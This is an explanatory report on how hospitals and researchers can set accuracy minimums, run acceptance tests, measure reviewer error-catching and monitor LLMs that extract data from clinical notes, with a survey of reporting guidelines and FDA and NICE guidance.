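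A single rule such as "F1 of at least 0.90" fits few uses, because a model can reach 0.90 with a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV of 82%, or with a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of 100%. The first model would suit trial pre-screening, but in an unreviewed record nearly one in five of its positive entries would be wrong. The second would miss 18% of trial candidates.

The same rule would reject some useful fields. Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, had an LLM judge seven aspects of a patient's condition, such as pain and impaired mobility, from notes written before treatment. The macro-averaged F1 was only 0.73 against expert annotations of 50 lung cancer patients. Yet adding these and other LLM-derived fields to a survival model raised its C-index from 0.64 to 0.72. The C-index is the share of comparable patient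 pairs for which a model correctly predicts who dies first.

That gain shows that the fields contain useful information, but individual values may still be wrong. After adjustment for stage and the other fields, lung cancer patients whom the LLM had labelled "high-risk" died at a lower rate than the rest (hazard ratio 0.71). The label may help a statistical model, but it should not appear in a patient's record.

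A better way to set a minimum is to ask the people who will use the data how many errors they could tolerate. These are invented examples:

| Field and use | Tolerable error | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HER2 status, 1,000 values a year entered without review | 5 wrong values a year | 99.5% of entered values right |
| Metastasis, to find 60 trial candidates a year | 3 missed candidates a year | Sensitivity of 95% |
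| Date of diagnosis, to check that a diagnosis is recent | 1 date in 10 off by more than 30 days | 90% within 30 days |
| Tumour size, for an average in a study | Average off by 1 mm | Mean error below 1 mm |

Researchers should also decide in advance whether the estimate or the lower limit of its confidence interval must reach the minimum. If the lower limit must reach a sensitivity of 90%, a model that finds 95 of 100 cases fails because its lower limit is 89%, while one that finds 190 of 200 passes with a lower limit of 91%. The first model may be just as good, so it makes sense to test it on more cases.

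Showing that a model meets a very strict minimum requires a large test sample. If reviewers find no errors in *n* values, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that at least 99.5% of HER2 values are right, they would have to check about 600 values and find no errors. A hospital that can't do this should have staff confirm each value.

A model will meet the acceptance standard on some fields and miss it on others. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared 22 open-source LLMs on stroke procedure reports from three hospitals. It recommends that software or non-experts fill in the well-defined fields and that experienced clinicians keep the complex ones. Non-experts produced most of the study's reference standard, so a hospital should use its own results to decide which fields belong in each group.

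### A local acceptance test

1. Fix the model version, prompt, settings and matching rule, and write down the minimum for each field.
2. Collect recent reports from every source the model will serve, including scanned and badly formatted ones.
3. Run the model exactly as it will run in use, and count failed outputs as failures.
4. Draw one random sample from the reports the model flagged and another from those it didn't.
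5. Shuffle the two samples together and have reviewers read them without seeing the model's answers.
6. Calculate PPV from the flagged sample, and estimate the number of missed cases from the unflagged one.
7. Measure sensitivity again on cases that staff found without the model, for example from lists of patients discussed at tumour boards.
8. Decide for each field whether to use the output, use it only after review, or not use it.

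Suppose a model flags 680 of 10,000 reports. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged reports and 400 of the others.

| | Reports | Read | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 680 | 200 | 56 | 680 × 56/200 = 190 |
| Not flagged | 9,320 | 400 | 1 | 9,320 × 1/400 = 23 |

PPV is 28%, and estimated sensitivity is 190 / (190 + 23), or 0.89. The reviewers read 29% of the flagged reports but only 4% of the others, so the one missed case they found represents about 23 missed cases. Dividing 56 by 57 ignores this difference in sampling and gives 0.98, which is too high.

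The sensitivity estimate of 0.89 is very uncertain. If reviewers find one missed case in 400 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in such a sample is 0.03 to 5.6. In 9,320 reports, that means between 1 and 130 missed cases, and a sensitivity between 0.59 and more than 0.99. The uncertainty in PPV has little effect, moving the estimate only between 0.87 and 0.91.

Even if reviewers found no missed cases in 400 unflagged reports, up to 3/400 of all unflagged reports (about 70 reports) could still contain the finding, so sensitivity could be as low as 0.73. To support a sensitivity of at least 0.90, they would have to read about 1,300 unflagged reports without finding a case.

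The unflagged sample can still reveal a large failure. If the model missed half of 200 true cases, 400 unflagged reports would contain about four of them, and the chance of finding none would be below 2%. The cases in step 7 give a more precise figure, but they may be easier than average because patients staff already know about often have clearly described disease. The two checks have different weaknesses, so a hospital should do both.

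In many published studies, researchers check only what the model reported. Kiermeyer and colleagues reviewed comorbidities that their LLM had found but the hospital's structured records lacked, and confirmed 98.9% of them in lung cancer patients and 96.4% in colon cancer patients. This is good evidence that the LLM rarely reported false comorbidities, but the review did not measure how many the LLM missed.

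### How clinical experts decide that an extraction is good enough

In practice, researchers often rely on much less formal checks. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) spent eight months working with nine researchers from seven cancer teams. Together they designed and used Libretto, a tool for describing a field to extract, running an LLM on patients' notes and checking each answer against its source. One researcher described verifying five patients at a time, revising the prompt until it did what they wanted, and then running it on 100.

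Correct results for five patients are weak evidence that a prompt is accurate. A prompt that is right for 80% of patients will get all five right 33% of the time. If the researcher keeps drawing new batches of five, the chance that at least one of the first three is perfect is about 70%, even if the revisions don't improve the prompt. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers could not quantify accuracy while they were checking and revising.

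The researchers also could not reliably predict which fields would be easy to extract. One expected cancer stage to be simple, but all three attempts to extract it ran into problems because doctors recorded different kinds of stage and the stage changed over time. Finding out why patients had not had a colonoscopy seemed harder, but it worked with little revision. In all, 12 of the 14 tasks ran into some obstacle. Newer models would probably remove some of these obstacles, since Libretto used GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, and processed notes in separate chunks. Even with a newer model, five patients would be too few for an adequate test.

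The experts knew where a model was likely to fail. One wanted to see its output for a patient who had stage II cancer at first and stage IV later. Looking for such patients is a good way to improve a prompt, but it can't measure average accuracy because the patients are not typical. Measuring average accuracy requires a frozen prompt and a random sample of new patients.

### Whether human review catches the errors

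A hospital may accept a weaker model if staff confirm each value. This can still save a lot of time. One system that Greß and colleagues reviewed cut chart review for kidney cancer from 86 to 12 minutes per patient. But this works only if reviewers notice the model's errors, and people tend to accept what a computer suggests (automation bias).

The clearest experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, used images. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

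Experience also seemed to reduce automation bias in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which 20 residents judged written breast imaging cases. Residents with more training were much less prone to it (odds ratio 0.09), but the study was too small to estimate the difference precisely.

Checking an extracted value should be easier than rating a mammogram, because the answer is usually in the text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a good reason to show reviewers the passage behind each value. But the review also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Highlighting a sentence could similarly make a reviewer less likely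 to read the addendum that corrects it.

There is little direct evidence on text extraction. Chow and colleagues found that seeing an LLM's draft changed pathologists' annotations of cancer reports very little on average. But those pathologists were building a reference standard, and a registrar with 200 reports to review may be less careful. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* describes a system in which users edit the LLM's output, and lists automation bias as a possible problem.

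A hospital can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. If it changes 40 correct values before review and the reviewers fix 28, they have caught 70%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 82%. If the model is 95% accurate and the reviewers do as well on its real errors, about 1.5% of values will still be wrong after review. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, and someone must correct any that the reviewers miss. Reviewers should also check some of the blank fields, since they won't find values the model missed by checking only the filled ones.

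### Checks after launch

A model that passes its acceptance test can get worse without anyone touching it. D’Ambrosio, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Data Curation Best Practices and Innovations for Real-World Evidence*, point out that health-record systems make background changes that can affect data transfers, and they recommend recurring validation. Some changes should trigger a new test at once:

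| Change | What can go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New report template | The model overlooks a value under a new heading or in a table | Test reports in the new template before the department adopts it |
| New staging edition | The list of permitted values lacks a new category, or the same tumour gets a different stage | Update the codes, store the edition with each value and retest the stage fields |
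| New model version | Answers change although the reports have not | Rerun a stored test set and read every changed answer |
| Update to the record system | Reports arrive cut short, twice or not at all | Compare the number and length of reports sent and received |

The ninth edition of the lung cancer staging rules divides the N2 category into N2a and N2b. If the database accepts only N2, software that forces each answer into a permitted value will record both as N2 without producing an error.

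Model updates are easy to overlook when a hospital uses an online service. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which tested LLMs on published sepsis trials, cautions that performance may change substantially with each version. A stored test set makes comparing versions quick because only the answers that differ need reading. Suppose a new version changes 30 answers, correcting 12 and introducing 18 new errors. It looks worse, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time. Reading the 18 new errors is more informative than comparing totals, since they may all come from one field.

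Between audits, software can automatically track blank fields, invalid codes and the share of reports flagged, but these measures may not reveal a serious decline in performance. In the example with 2% prevalence, 1,000 reports a month produce about 68 flags, of which 19 are true cases. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, the model would find only 10 cases, and the total number of flags would drop to 59. That drop would look like normal variation, because the number of flags already varies by about 8 from month to month.

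Regular audits are therefore necessary even when the counts look stable. A hospital could review 50 flagged reports each quarter, plus every case the model missed that staff found another way. Over a year that gives 200 flagged reports, enough for a reasonable estimate of PPV. Pooling the quarters makes sense only if the model and the reports have not changed during the year.

### Reporting guidelines

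*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist that fits most LLM extraction studies. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the design and task. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists TRIPOD-LLM for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM.

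STARD-AI adapts STARD, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, to AI. It is meant for diagnostic studies, but an extraction study has the same structure, with a model in place of the test and a reference standard to compare it with. Several original STARD items address common gaps in extraction studies. They cover a table comparing test results with the reference standard, the handling of missing and indeterminate results, whether the researchers set the threshold in advance, and whether those who judged the reference had seen the test results.

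Following a checklist makes a study easier to judge but not necessarily better. Researchers can address every item of TRIPOD-LLM even if they tested the model on only 30 reports from one hospital.

### What regulators ask for

The 2024 FDA guidance covers drugs and biological products, and its recommendations are not binding. If a company uses AI to extract study variables, FDA recommends that the study protocol describe the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised it, and the measures used to validate it. FDA does not endorse any particular AI technology or set a minimum accuracy.

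How much validation a variable needs depends on how far errors could change the result. The most rigorous option is to verify the variable for every patient. A company can also verify it only for patients the algorithm flagged, or only for those it did not flag, or estimate its accuracy in a representative sample. FDA also recommends a quantitative bias analysis, which recalculates the result for plausible values of sensitivity and specificity. It warns that routine records do not usually capture tumour progression by trial criteria such as RECIST, so a company that uses a substitute has to justify it.

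This version still appears to be current for drug studies. D'Ambrosio and colleagues, at Duke University's health policy institute, used it in February 2026 and wrote that detailed guidance on using AI to prepare health-record data was underdeveloped. The FDA has separate guidance for medical devices, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025).

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, added guidance on unstructured data in September 2025, according to Walker's *NICE updates real-world evidence framework to include new guidance on unstructured data*. In *Assessing data suitability*, NICE asks companies to report the LLM's version, configuration and prompting strategy, the annotators' skills and how well they agreed, and results for important subgroups.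 It also asks them to explain how the test reports differ from those in the study, whether the annotators had information that the model lacked, and how the model's errors might affect the analysis.

NICE sets no minimum for accuracy because the acceptable level depends on the application. It also expects the same openness about human abstraction as about model extraction, which is reasonable because human reviewers often disagree. In a separate statement, *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, NICE asks companies to follow established checklists and report the risks they have identified.

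### What a published validation should disclose

| Topic | What to state |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will act on the output, and the minimum set for each field before the test |
| Reports | Hospitals, dates, sampling method, exclusions and the prevalence of each finding |
| Development | Which reports and patients served to build the model or revise the prompt |
| Model | Name, version, settings, full prompt and date of the run |
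| Reference standard | Who made it, what they could see and how often they agreed |
| Scoring | Matching rule, and the treatment of blanks and failed outputs |
| Results | Confusion matrix for each field, with confidence intervals |
| Errors | Number of serious errors, results by subgroup and the likely effect on the intended analysis |
| Routine use | Who reviews the output, what share of errors they catch and what triggers a new test |
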